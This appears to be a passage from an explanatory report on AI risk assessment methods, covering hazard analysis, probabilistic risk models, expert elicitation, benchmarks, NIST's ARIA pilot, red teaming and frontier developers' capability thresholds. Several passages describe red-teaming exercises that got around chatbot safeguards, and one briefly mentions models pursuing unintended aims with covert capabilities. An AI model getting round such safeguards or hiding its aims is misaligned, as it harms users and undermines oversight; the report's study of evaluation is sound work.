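Long use in other fields is a reason to try these methods on AI, but it is weak evidence that they work. In *Failure mode and effects analysis too little for too much?*, Dean Franklin, Shebl and Barber (2012) found that FMEA in healthcare "appears to have no evidence that its outcomes are valid and reliable" (quoted by Westgard). Aviation has a good safety record, but it also relies on certification tests, backup systems, pilot training and accident investigations, so the effect of hazard analysis is hard to isolate.

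There is also little evidence that the analyses prevent harm. Färlin-Helin and colleagues note that FMEA studies usually recommend corrective actions but seldom report that failures fell afterwards. In the 62 radiotherapy studies that Hindmarsh and colleagues reviewed, the most common recommendations were new procedures, extra checks and training. Few proposed redesigning the process to remove the source of a failure. An AI team might respond to every hazard by adding a human check, until the checkers have too many alerts to read properly.

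Some of the assumptions behind these methods hold for AI. The housing model has a defined function, and the city can list the form, the records, the software and the people around it. FMEA especially suits the form and the link to the records, because they fail much as other software does. STPA suits the relationships between managers, caseworkers and applicants, which would need examining even if the ranking came from a paper formula.

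FMEA and STPA fit the model itself less well. FMEA depends on analysts being able to say how a part might fail, but a trained model can be accurate on average and wrong about a group that nobody thought to check. Its errors may not come from any identifiable faulty part. Engineers can estimate how often a valve fails from experience with thousands of similar valves, while a new model has no such record, and retraining can change its errors. STPA also requires analysts to work out what a controller takes to be the state of the thing it controls. They can ask a caseworker or look at a thermostat's design, but they can't reliably read it from a neural network. *RL-STPA* (2026) reinterprets STPA's steps for systems that learn by trial and error, because the steps no longer correspond neatly to engineered components.

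General-purpose models also lack a defined function. The city can describe what its ranking model is for, but the developer of a large language model can't list everything users will do with it. Ziosi and colleagues say that frontier AI is complex and general-purpose, which makes it harder to apply methods designed for bounded, predictable systems. They describe a proposed adaptation that starts from a model's capabilities, its knowledge and what its setting allows it to do, rather than from its parts. A hazard analysis of such a model is more manageable when it covers one application at a time, and analysts need to repeat it when the supplier changes the model or the application gains new tools.

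## Expert estimates and numerical risk models

A hazard analysis can show how a system might cause harm, but deciding how much to spend on prevention may also require an estimate of how often that harm would occur. Assessors can count past cases of common failures. When there are few or none, they can divide the path to harm into steps, estimate how likely each step is and multiply the results. Engineers call this probabilistic risk assessment. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1975 study of US nuclear reactors as the method's first large-scale use. The study combined event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts with a mishap, such as a loss of coolant, and branches according to whether each safety system works. A fault tree starts with the accident and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

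### How an event chain gives a probability

Suppose the city worries that criminals will use AI to break into its housing-benefit system and stop payments to tenants. Its analysts estimate a value for each of three steps, giving a range they are 90% sure contains the true value. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Step | Best estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts per year | 10 | 5 to 20 |
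| Chance that an attempt succeeds with AI help | 1% | 0.25% to 4% |
| Chance that a successful break-in stops payments | 10% | 2.5% to 40% |

expected events per year = 10 × 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.01

That is about one event per century. The analysts must estimate each probability on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. Criminals who can break in are probably also better than average at causing damage, so the 10% should apply to them, not to all attackers. The analysts can repeat the calculation for attackers without AI. If unaided attempts succeed 0.5% of the time and nothing else changes, the rate is 0.005 a year, so AI doubles the risk, an increase that risk modellers call uplift.

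The result is much less certain than any single step. If all three values are at the bottom of their ranges, the rate is about 0.0003 a year, or once in 3,200 years. If all three are at the top, it is 0.32 a year, or about once in three years. Both extremes are unlikely if the errors are independent. In that case, and if each estimate is as likely to be too high by a given factor as too low, the 90% range for the result is about 0.00125 to 0.08 a year. The top of that range is 64 times the bottom, compared with 16 times for the most uncertain step.

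The errors are probably not independent, though. An analyst who overestimates AI will probably overestimate both the number of attempts and how often they succeed, which widens the range back towards the extremes. With independent errors, the average is about 0.022 a year, more than double the best estimate, because high values raise an average more than low values reduce it. Analysts usually calculate the range and the average by simulation, drawing a value for each step thousands of times and multiplying the values in each set.

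### Asking experts for the numbers

When there is no data for a step, analysts ask experts for estimates. The best-known procedure is the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes how it works. Experts read the same briefing and separately write estimates with reasons. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their estimates, often over several rounds. Three rounds typically take three to four months. A risk assessment of five US nuclear plants, published in 1990, used several hundred experts over several years.

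When experts make their first estimates separately, a confident speaker can't set everyone's starting point. The discussion can then reveal that two people have understood a question differently, but the experts can also converge on a wrong answer.

Roger Cooke's "classical model" adds a test of accuracy. As *Expert Elicitation* explains, the experts answer both the real questions and calibration questions from their field whose answers are known. For example, a panel on ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) might estimate how many attacks an agency recorded last year. The analysts then score each expert on statistical accuracy and informativeness. Statistical accuracy is how well the stated probabilities match the answers. About 18 of twenty 90% ranges should contain the true value, so an expert whose ranges contain only nine is overconfident. Informativeness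 is how narrow the ranges are. An expert who always answers "between zero and a billion" may capture the true values, but the ranges are too wide to be useful. The analysts multiply the two scores to get each expert's weight, and experts with very poor accuracy can get a weight of zero.

Weighting experts by performance usually beats a plain average on the calibration questions. Colson and Cooke's *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* examines 33 professionally commissioned studies from 2006 to 2015 and finds that performance weighting did better in all but one. That comparison is too favourable, because the same questions were used to set and test the weights. Cross-validation avoids this by setting the weights with some of the calibration questions and testing them on the rest. Resources' *Respectability Looming for Expert Judgment* presents cross-validated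 results for 62 studies and concludes that performance weighting is worthwhile. However, its measure combines accuracy and informativeness, so a weighted panel can score higher by giving narrower ranges even if they contain the truth less often.

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) looked at point predictions instead. With performance weights, taking the median of the experts' combined distribution improved predictions by 58% over a baseline that combined only the experts' medians. With equal weights, the improvement was 29%, so much of the benefit came from combining whole distributions, which doesn't require calibration questions.

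All these tests use questions with known answers, so the weights help with the real question only if the same skill applies to both. This is plausible for a volcanologist who answers calibration questions about past eruptions. It is less plausible for AI, because someone who knows last year's ransomware figures may have no special insight into how a future model would change them.

### Numerical models of AI risk

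Demand for such estimates is growing. Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, developers of the most advanced models should estimate and model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods. Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code doesn't define these methods and that experts have not agreed on any.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework and workbook for estimating the risks of an AI system. The assessor starts with the system's capabilities instead of its parts and traces how those capabilities could lead to harm in society. The assessor then assigns each risk a broad band for likelihood and another for severity, each of which may span a factor of ten, and records the assumptions. The workbook combines the assessor's estimates into a report card. Wisakanto and colleagues want assessors to calibrate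 their analysis against test results and experience with comparable systems. This can correct mistakes about what a model can do, but it can't show whether the estimated chance of a catastrophe is right.

Campos and colleagues proposed a broader risk management framework in 2025. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the framework adapts practices from nuclear power and aviation and uses risk modelling to analyse how a risk could turn into concrete harm. It describes a process for developers to follow and contains no forecast to compare with outcomes.

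The most detailed estimates come from SaferAI, a non-profit organisation. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine types of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. The chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step, such as getting into a network and moving through it. The researchers first estimated each quantity for a world without useful AI, using incident data, case studies and expert review. They then estimated how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve particular tasks from two cybersecurity benchmarks.

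Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached answered these questions for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. The scenario had ten quantities and five levels of AI ability, so a full set of answers was 50 estimates, each with a range and reasons. The experts discussed their answers in a workshop and then revised them. The researchers weighted all nine experts equally. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the no-AI baseline, apparently because they overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

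A language model playing five expert characters produced the estimates for the other eight scenarios, and one human expert checked them for implausible values. On the ransomware scenario, where the model's estimates can be compared with human ones, its probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average. But its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower, and the humans' estimate of the total increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times the model's.

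In the models, AI increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios at the level of ability available in late 2025. Murray and colleagues give two reasons why the risk fell in the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The language model generated arguments that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. It also replaced wide, lopsided baseline ranges with narrower, more symmetrical ones. This change lowered the average even where the best estimate barely moved, so at least part of the apparent fall comes from the method.

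Nobody has checked the estimated uplift against outcomes. Murray and colleagues say that no objective data links a benchmark score to an increase in real attacks. Even the baselines are uncertain, because attackers don't publish their failures and victims often don't report attacks. The models assume that attackers can get around an AI system's safeguards and leave out improvements in defence. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

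To test language models as estimators, Lorenz and Fritz hid one AI agent's success rate on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked a panel of simulated experts to estimate it from the other agents' results. The two strongest models were wrong by an average of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for simple averages. This is good evidence that a language model can fill a gap in a table of benchmark scores, but not that it can estimate how many criminals will take up ransomware. On one benchmark, the largest errors came when the hidden agent was better than all the others, which is the usual situation when a developer assesses a new frontier model. The panels' stated ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark, so a risk model that treated them as 90% ranges would understate its uncertainty.

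Two other projects asked people to estimate harm. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, covers self-spreading programs that destroy data. In its small pilot survey, cybersecurity experts and successful forecasters estimated the probability that a worm would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026. Their median estimate roughly tripled when they assumed that AI able to write the necessary attack code was widely available. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts, participants estimated how severe the harm from each of a list of risks would be over five years, in two scenarios. The five-year period has only just begun, so these estimates cannot yet be checked against outcomes. The severity scale also covers ten kinds of harm, so comparing risks requires value judgments that outcome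 data cannot settle, such as how many deaths are as bad as systematic voter suppression.

### Forecasters' record on AI

There are few outcomes to check these estimates against, so the next best evidence is how well people have predicted AI progress in general. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

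Some of the errors were very large. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but the score reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd reports that AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

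These misses are related. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent acceleration would last, and that his forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one. Anyone who assumed the slower trend would continue would have been wrong about mathematics, programming and revenue together. But most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. So people who underestimate what AI can do don't necessarily underestimate its effects on society, and a risk estimate depends on both.

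SaferAI's design avoids part of this problem because its experts estimated the risk at a given level of AI ability and did not have to predict when AI would reach it. When a stronger model appears, an analyst can enter its benchmark results without asking the experts again, until models solve every task in the benchmark.

Forecasting bots have caught up with skilled human forecasters on two tests. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie (p = 0.935). A year earlier the gap was 20 points. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reports that AI agents have become statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench. Neither result measures how accurately bots or people would forecast a disaster.

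### From short questions to rare disasters

Forecasting tournaments have many questions that resolve within months, so their results soon distinguish skilled forecasters from lucky ones. Rare disasters provide almost no such feedback. If one expert puts the annual chance of a catastrophe at 1% and another at 0.1%, the chance of ten years without one is about 90% under the first estimate and 99% under the second. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence about which estimate is better, and by then the AI systems the experts had in mind will be long out of date.

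Many risk estimates, like the worm survey's, are also conditional. The survey's higher estimate applied only if the attack-writing ability was widely available, so it could be right even if no such worm appears in 2026. Lorenz and Fritz make the more general point that almost any single outcome is compatible with a wide range of underlying rates. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that it is still unknown whether skill on ordinary questions carries over to conditional ones.

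Severity is also difficult to forecast. Murray and colleagues expect damage per attack to have a "fat tail", meaning that a few enormous losses account for much of the total. People find such extremes hard to estimate intuitively, and a forecaster can do well on hundreds of everyday questions without having to predict an extreme loss.

The early steps of a chain are easier to check. The city can log serious attempts and successful break-ins, and compare them with its estimates of 10 attempts a year and a 1% success rate. Because it expects only about one success every ten years, it would have to pool its records with other cities to test the success rate. The estimate for the last step would still rest mostly on judgement.

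### The case for explicit numbers

Even when estimates are this uncertain, a number is easier to correct than a word like "unlikely". If the city logs 40 serious attempts a year instead of 10, the estimated rate rises from 0.01 to 0.04, and anyone can see why. Nobody could say whether 40 attempts contradict "unlikely", because one official might use the word for 1% and another for 20%.

Numerical estimates also make disagreements easier to locate. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated an earlier ransomware study with simulated experts, the results differed systematically from the human panel's. They traced the difference to an ambiguous question, reworded it and got consistent answers. SaferAI's figures have attracted similarly specific criticism. In the online discussion of *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, the researchers agreed that relying on two benchmarks was probably their main limitation,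 and added that some experts had thought a benchmark task was irrelevant to the step they were estimating. One reader suspected that asking experts about the final outcome would work better than asking about each step in a chain. Researchers could test this on common attacks by having one panel estimate the steps and another the total, then comparing both with the following year's records.

The main objection is false precision. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a single figure can hide uncertainty, especially when managers use it to compare very different risks or to allocate money. They add that some harms, such as discrimination, are hard to express as an estimate. Publishing a range helps, and the EU's Code of Practice allows this. For the city, a range that reflects the uncertainty would run from about once in 12 years to once in 800 years, even if the errors are independent.

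The city can't use a range that wide to determine whether it meets a limit of one event per century, but the estimate can still help with some choices. Because the model multiplies the steps together, a safeguard that halves the success rate of break-ins halves the risk wherever in the range the true figure lies, as long as attackers don't respond by trying more often.

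## Benchmarks, red teaming and field tests

Tests record what an AI system does, so they can show that the beliefs people report about it in questionnaires, ratings and expert estimates are wrong. But they show only how the system behaved under test conditions, while risk depends on how likely and how severe harm would be in use. Judging risk from test results therefore requires an inference, which differs between benchmarks, red teaming and field tests.

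A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. In red teaming, people or programs try to make a system misbehave. In field testing, ordinary people use the system under realistic conditions. The table shows all three applied to the city's housing-benefit chatbot.

| Test | What the city observes | What else must be true before a bad result is evidence of risk |
|---|---|---|
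| Benchmark | The share of 500 written questions about benefit rules that the chatbot gets right | The questions resemble the ones tenants ask, and tenants would lose money by following the wrong answers |
| Red teaming | Whether testers can get the chatbot to reveal another tenant's details | Someone outside the test has the motive and skill to do the same, and no other control would stop them |
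| Field test | How people phrase their questions, which answers they believe and what they do next | The testers resemble the city's tenants and would behave the same way with their own rent at stake |

If a red team finds no failures, that is weak evidence of safety unless the testers were skilled and had enough time. One successful attack proves that a failure is possible, but it doesn't show how often the failure would occur, because the testers chose what to try. Developers also use these methods to test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a weapon.

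### Whether benchmarks measure what their names suggest

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Twenty-nine experts recorded what each paper set out to measure, how it chose and scored its tasks, and what it concluded. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions covered contested concepts, such as harmlessness. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so readers of the rest can't easily tell whether one model's small lead over another is due to chance.

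The choice of questions can also limit what a score means. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that reuses a mathematics exam designed to be taken without a calculator. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score doesn't predict how a model will handle larger numbers.

Just over half of the papers (53.4%) offered some evidence of construct validity, a generous count that includes papers that only suggested their design captured users' intentions better. Only 31.2% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting, the comparison a risk assessor most needs. These percentages are approximate, because two reviewers who independently coded the same 46 papers reached only moderate agreement, averaging 0.52 on a version of kappa.

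Another way to check a benchmark is to compare how it ranks models with how other benchmarks of the same thing rank them. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 that gave usable rankings. Benchmarks of capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge mostly produced similar rankings, even when they were meant to measure different capabilities. Safety benchmarks with the same label often produced different rankings. For bias, refusal of harmful requests and detection of unsafe content, the correlations between rankings were often close to zero or negative.

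Two benchmarks tended to rank models similarly if both used the same format, such as multiple choice or free answers judged by a language model. A shared format mattered more than a shared concept label, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138 in a regression that included both.

Scores on BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, can depend on reasoning ability as well as bias. In a typical question, Maria and John go to the gym together, and the model must say which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might an unbiased model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that ranking models by BBQ accuracy gave an order closer to the rankings from reasoning benchmarks than to those from other bias benchmarks. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new commercial model, so a better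 score may only mean that the new model reasons better.

Low correlations don't prove that the safety benchmarks are badly made, because "bias" may cover several unrelated kinds of behaviour. Desai and colleagues say that many safety concepts may have more than one dimension. They did not separate out general ability, which could explain some of the overlap between benchmarks. Whatever explains the low correlations, a company can't use one bias score as evidence about bias in general.

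An average score can also hide inconsistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants. Each model answered every question six times, and the researchers calculated the chance that it would answer all four variants in a group correctly four times each. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 85.8% on this stricter measure.

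Suppose a model makes one mistake in its 24 answers to a group of questions. Its single-try score is 23/24, or 96%. There are 15 ways to pick four of its six attempts at the question it once got wrong, and only 5 of them leave out the mistake, so the model's score for the group is 5/15, or 33%.

The gap would be even larger if mistakes were spread evenly. A model with a 3% error rate per attempt would get 16 in a row right only 61% of the time (0.97 to the power of 16). The best models did much better than that, so their mistakes must cluster on particular questions. This matters for risk because a chatbot that is right 97% of the time may be wrong nearly every time for one type of tenant.

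Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier panel had got wrong, so these failure rates don't apply to easy questions in general. People answered 90.8% of the original questions in the final set correctly, even though the researchers had removed any that fewer than three of four people could solve. Each person answered a question only once, so the study has no human figure to compare with 16 correct answers in a row.

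Kelly and colleagues keep 432 of their questions private so that developers can't train models on them. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation will also grade models on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Keeping questions private protects scores from leaks but makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the questions measure the right thing.

### NIST's ARIA pilot

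NIST's programme for Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) combines scripted tests, red teaming and field testing. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications for the pilot, ARIA 0.1. Mark Przybocki, a NIST division chief, said the programme combines methods because a single number is often not enough to describe how a complex system performs (GovCIO Media & Research, *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*).

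All the applications were chatbots based on language models, each built for at least one of three harmless scenarios that stood in for more serious risks. In TV Spoilers, the chatbot had to discuss a series without giving away the plot, as a substitute for protecting private or dangerous information. In Meal Planner, it had to respect a user's diet, as a substitute for avoiding risks of personalisation such as harmful bias. In Pathfinder, it gave travel advice, and the risk was that it would confidently state something false.

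Harmless scenarios let members of the public take part safely, but evaluators must also infer from the results how an application would handle real risks. A developer might protect medical records far more carefully than the ending of a sitcom. It is also unclear why an application that loses track of a nut allergy should be more likely to discriminate.

The scripted tests, which NIST calls model testing, used only three prompts for TV Spoilers, eight for Meal Planner and five for Pathfinder (NIST, 2025). Red teamers tried to break each application's guardrail, a rule about what it may and may not tell the user. Withholding permitted information also counted as a violation, so an application couldn't pass by refusing everything. Field testers used the applications for their own purposes, such as planning a trip.

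Humane Intelligence, a non-profit organisation, ran the red teaming online in September and October 2024. Any adult living in the United States could join, and 457 people enrolled (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025, *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*).

#### How annotators and testers judged the dialogues

Seven annotators labelled 508 dialogues. They judged whether a risk was present, whether the application had broken its guardrail, how useful and relevant its answers were, how the conversation went, and whether the application sounded confident or persuasive. Of the 1,582 annotations, 964 were about risk and only 62 were about how the conversation went.

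Annotators often found it difficult to decide whether an application had broken its guardrail. Of the 741 times they reached that question, they answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, and couldn't decide 111 times (15%). NIST also gives a second set of "calibrated" decisions, with 49 yes, 218 no and none undecided. The totals don't show how often two annotators agreed about the same dialogue, so it's unclear from them whether calibration made the labels more reliable.

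Testers filled in questionnaires after each task. Field testers rated the information on seven-point scales, for example from unhelpful to helpful, and said whether the application had revealed a spoiler, ignored their diet or given false travel information. Red teamers reported how many attacks they had tried and how many had worked.

NIST also asked field testers how likely they were to cook the recommended meal or take the recommended trip. Of the testers' answers, these are the most useful for judging whether bad advice would lead to harm, but NIST left these out of the pilot's scores.

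#### How the index combines the results

The final score is called the Contextual Robustness Index. Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, describe it as a measurement tree, in which each score summarises the scores below it. The pilot's calculation has five steps:

1. Convert every label and questionnaire answer to a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 is the highest risk.
2. Summarise the results for each question across all the sessions.
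3. Combine the questions into one score from the annotators and another from the testers, using means, or medians for the field testers' answers.
4. Average those two scores to get a result for each kind of test. Model testing has only an annotators' score.
5. Take the highest of the three results as the overall score.

An evaluator can trace a high score down the tree to the question that caused it. NIST published three examples, which draw on 196 annotated sessions and on questionnaires from 51 red teamers and 19 field testers.

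| | Application A (Pathfinder) | Application B (TV Spoilers) | Application C (Meal Planner) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| **Overall score** | **2.88** | **4.29** | **6.30** |

#### Where the tests disagreed

The meal planner did badly in the scripted test and much better with real users. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that the users may have missed faults that the annotators noticed, that the application may handle automated prompts poorly, or that the script may not resemble the way people plan meals. The field test understated the risk if users missed faults, while the overall score overstates it if the script was unrealistic. The pilot results aren't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

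The index takes the highest of the three results, so the meal planner's overall score of 6.30 comes entirely from the scripted test and would be the same if the red teamers and field testers had found nothing wrong. A simple average would be about 4.2. Taking the maximum is cautious, since good results elsewhere can't cancel out a serious problem in one test, but it also means the overall score can rest on the least certain measurement. Greenberg and colleagues note that the high scores behind the 6.30 came from small samples.

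Annotators and users disagreed about the TV application. The typical field tester strongly disagreed that it had revealed spoilers, which gave it a risk score of 0 on that question. Annotators who read the field-test dialogues gave it 3.26 for guardrail violations. They may have counted cases where the application withheld permitted information. But someone who hasn't seen a series may also not recognise a spoiler, just as a tenant may not recognise an invented deadline. Users can report whether an application was helpful and whether they trusted it, but they can't reliably report errors they don't recognise.

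Some of the questions may not distinguish between applications. In field testing, the annotators' scores for superfluous information were 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42 for three applications doing different tasks. All three may have been equally wordy, but an indicator that hardly varies adds about the same amount to every score and doesn't help a buyer choose.

#### The limits that NIST states

NIST warns against comparing the three overall scores because each is for a different application and task. The index also has no measure of uncertainty yet, so Greenberg and colleagues consider it better suited to describing one system than to ranking several. The pilot scored only whether the applications were valid and reliable, not whether they were fair or secure. After testing ended, NIST decided which questions would count toward that score. It intends to include this step when designing future evaluations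 and to explore giving some questions more weight than others.

Greenberg and colleagues list formal validation of the index as future work. NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* says that ARIA is not designed for operational, oversight, reporting or certification purposes. In the pilot, people from outside the design team used working applications, a strength that most tool evaluations lack. But nobody compared the scores with an independent outcome, so it isn't known whether an application that scores 6 causes more harm than one that scores 3.

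On 18 September 2026, NIST published the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which outlines the components of an ARIA-style evaluation. Two months earlier, an international network of government institutes completed its first guidance on good practice in AI evaluation, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Written procedures should make it easier for a second team to repeat an evaluation, but until one does, nobody will know whether two teams would score the same application similarly.

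### The unpublished red-teaming exercise

The 30 highest scorers in ARIA's online red teaming formed the team for a second exercise, at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, in October 2024. Humane Intelligence organised it with a US government partner that Kennedy and colleagues don't name. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* describes the event as part of ARIA and reports around 40 participants.

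The exercise aimed to find weaknesses in products from four companies, including a language model from Meta and a tool for generating video avatars. It also aimed to find out whether NIST's generative AI profile, which lists twelve risks, was useful for evaluating real products. Two teams of testers tried to produce failures in six risk categories. They also assessed how well the categories worked as a guide for red teaming, which developers often don't do when they borrow a risk list.

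Some of the categories were too vaguely defined to be useful in practice, according to The Decoder's summary of a WIRED investigation. Kennedy and colleagues cite a similar criticism of popular risk lists, that they are too general for most exercises because norms differ between settings. Both points are plausible, since a tester who has to produce a failure in a category needs to know what would count. But without the full results, other users of the profile can't see which categories caused trouble, how many testers complained or what definitions would have worked better.

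The participants wrote a report, but it was never published. One of them confirms this in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), and notes that this was in January 2025. People familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials withheld it to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration. NIST and the Department of Commerce declined to comment, so the reason remains unconfirmed.

The best-known result is that the testers found 139 new ways to get around the products' safeguards. The safeguards clearly had gaps, but the total doesn't measure risk. It depends on how long the testers worked and how similar two attacks must be to count as one, and it doesn't show how many of the attacks a real criminal would use or how much damage they would do.

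Other red-teaming exercises have similar problems. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) found no consensus on the scope, structure or assessment criteria for red teaming, and warned that using it to answer every regulatory concern "verges on security theater". CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* says that what counts as a failure or a harm is often subjective. At one public event, judges worked through the weekend to evaluate every submission by hand.

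Organisers can settle some of these questions in advance. *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (2026) offers a rubric for checking whether a test scenario's objective is concrete, measurable and reflective of realistic weaknesses. The city could apply it by replacing "make the chatbot violate privacy" with "obtain the address of a tenant other than yourself". Two judges would probably agree on whether a tester had obtained the address.

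### When expert graders disagree

Many harms are harder to define than a leaked address, so evaluators often ask experts to grade a system's answers. In the mental health study *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, three certified psychiatrists graded 360 responses from four language models without knowing which model had written each one. Their agreement was poor on every factor, even though they used detailed five-point scales and had practised together for 90 minutes.

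Even on the factor with the best agreement, the intraclass correlation for a single rater was only 0.295. When the three psychiatrists' scores were averaged, the correlation ranged from 0.223 to 0.556 across the eight factors, which is still low for a decision about safety. The psychiatrists disagreed most about responses that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, and least about responses that might punish behaviour related to attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. The gap between the suicide and attention-deficit responses was only 0.14 points (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.26), so the evidence that experts disagree more when the stakes are higher is fairly weak.

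The evidence that the psychiatrists applied different standards is much stronger. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the responses a 2 for keeping to proper boundaries, including 163 of the 170 that a second psychiatrist gave a 4. Random error would not produce such a regular pattern.

In interviews, the strict psychiatrist said a response earned a high grade only if it explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI, not a professional. The lenient one was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. More generally, one psychiatrist looked first for anything that could hurt the user, another asked whether the response would encourage someone to seek help, and the third emphasised cultural context. The study treats these as three coherent clinical philosophies.

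That reading is plausible, but it rests on explanations that three people gave after they had finished grading. Some of the disagreement also looks avoidable, because the gap on boundaries would probably have been much smaller if the rubric had stated whether a response must say it comes from an AI. But choosing that rule depends on what an AI should do for a person in distress, which more careful grading can't settle. The study also has no data on patients, so it can't show whose standard would best protect them.

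The paper defines its two harm scales inconsistently. It first says that 5 is the best score on every factor, but later says that higher scores on the harm factors mean more harm. The strict psychiatrist gave the highest harm scores, so it is unclear whether this psychiatrist considered the responses more dangerous or safer than any other rater did.

The psychiatrists also disagreed more about some models' responses than others. Their scores on boundaries varied most for GPT-5, differing from their mean by an average of 0.92 points, compared with 0.76 for Grok-4. A developer who finds that graders agree about one model's answers would therefore need to check their agreement again when grading another's.

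## Capability thresholds used by frontier AI developers

Companies that build frontier AI models use test results to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. They publish safety frameworks that list dangerous abilities and set a capability threshold for each one, meaning a level of ability at which the company has said it will do more to prevent harm. The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind differ in detail but grew out of the same procedure:

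1. Describe a scenario of severe harm, such as a terrorist group releasing a virus.
2. Set a threshold, which is what a model would have to be able to do to make that scenario much more likely.
3. Test each new model for signs that it is near the threshold.
4. Add the safeguards that the framework requires at that level.
5. Decide whether the safeguards are good enough to release the model.

A developer that follows these steps does not need to estimate the probability of the catastrophe, which is an advantage because estimates for rare disasters are very uncertain. The developer must still assume that the threshold is in the right place and that the tests can detect a model that has reached it.

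OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as severe if it kills or seriously injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three capabilities that could lead to such harm: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High threshold would make an existing danger significantly worse and generally needs safeguards before release. A model at the Critical threshold could create an unprecedented danger, so it also needs safeguards during development.

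Anthropic also has thresholds for novel biological and chemical weapons and for automating AI research. In the April 2026 version of its policy, the research threshold was AI that doubles the 2018–2024 rate of progress in overall AI capabilities, according to Anthropic's version history. But Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, relies heavily on written arguments called Risk Reports and includes rules for when outsiders review them. The section on misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developers did not intend) in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues for eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

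Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that, of twelve developers, only Google DeepMind had a framework covering all four of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. The paper also found that the framework often left the company discretion, with phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

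### One threshold from scenario to release

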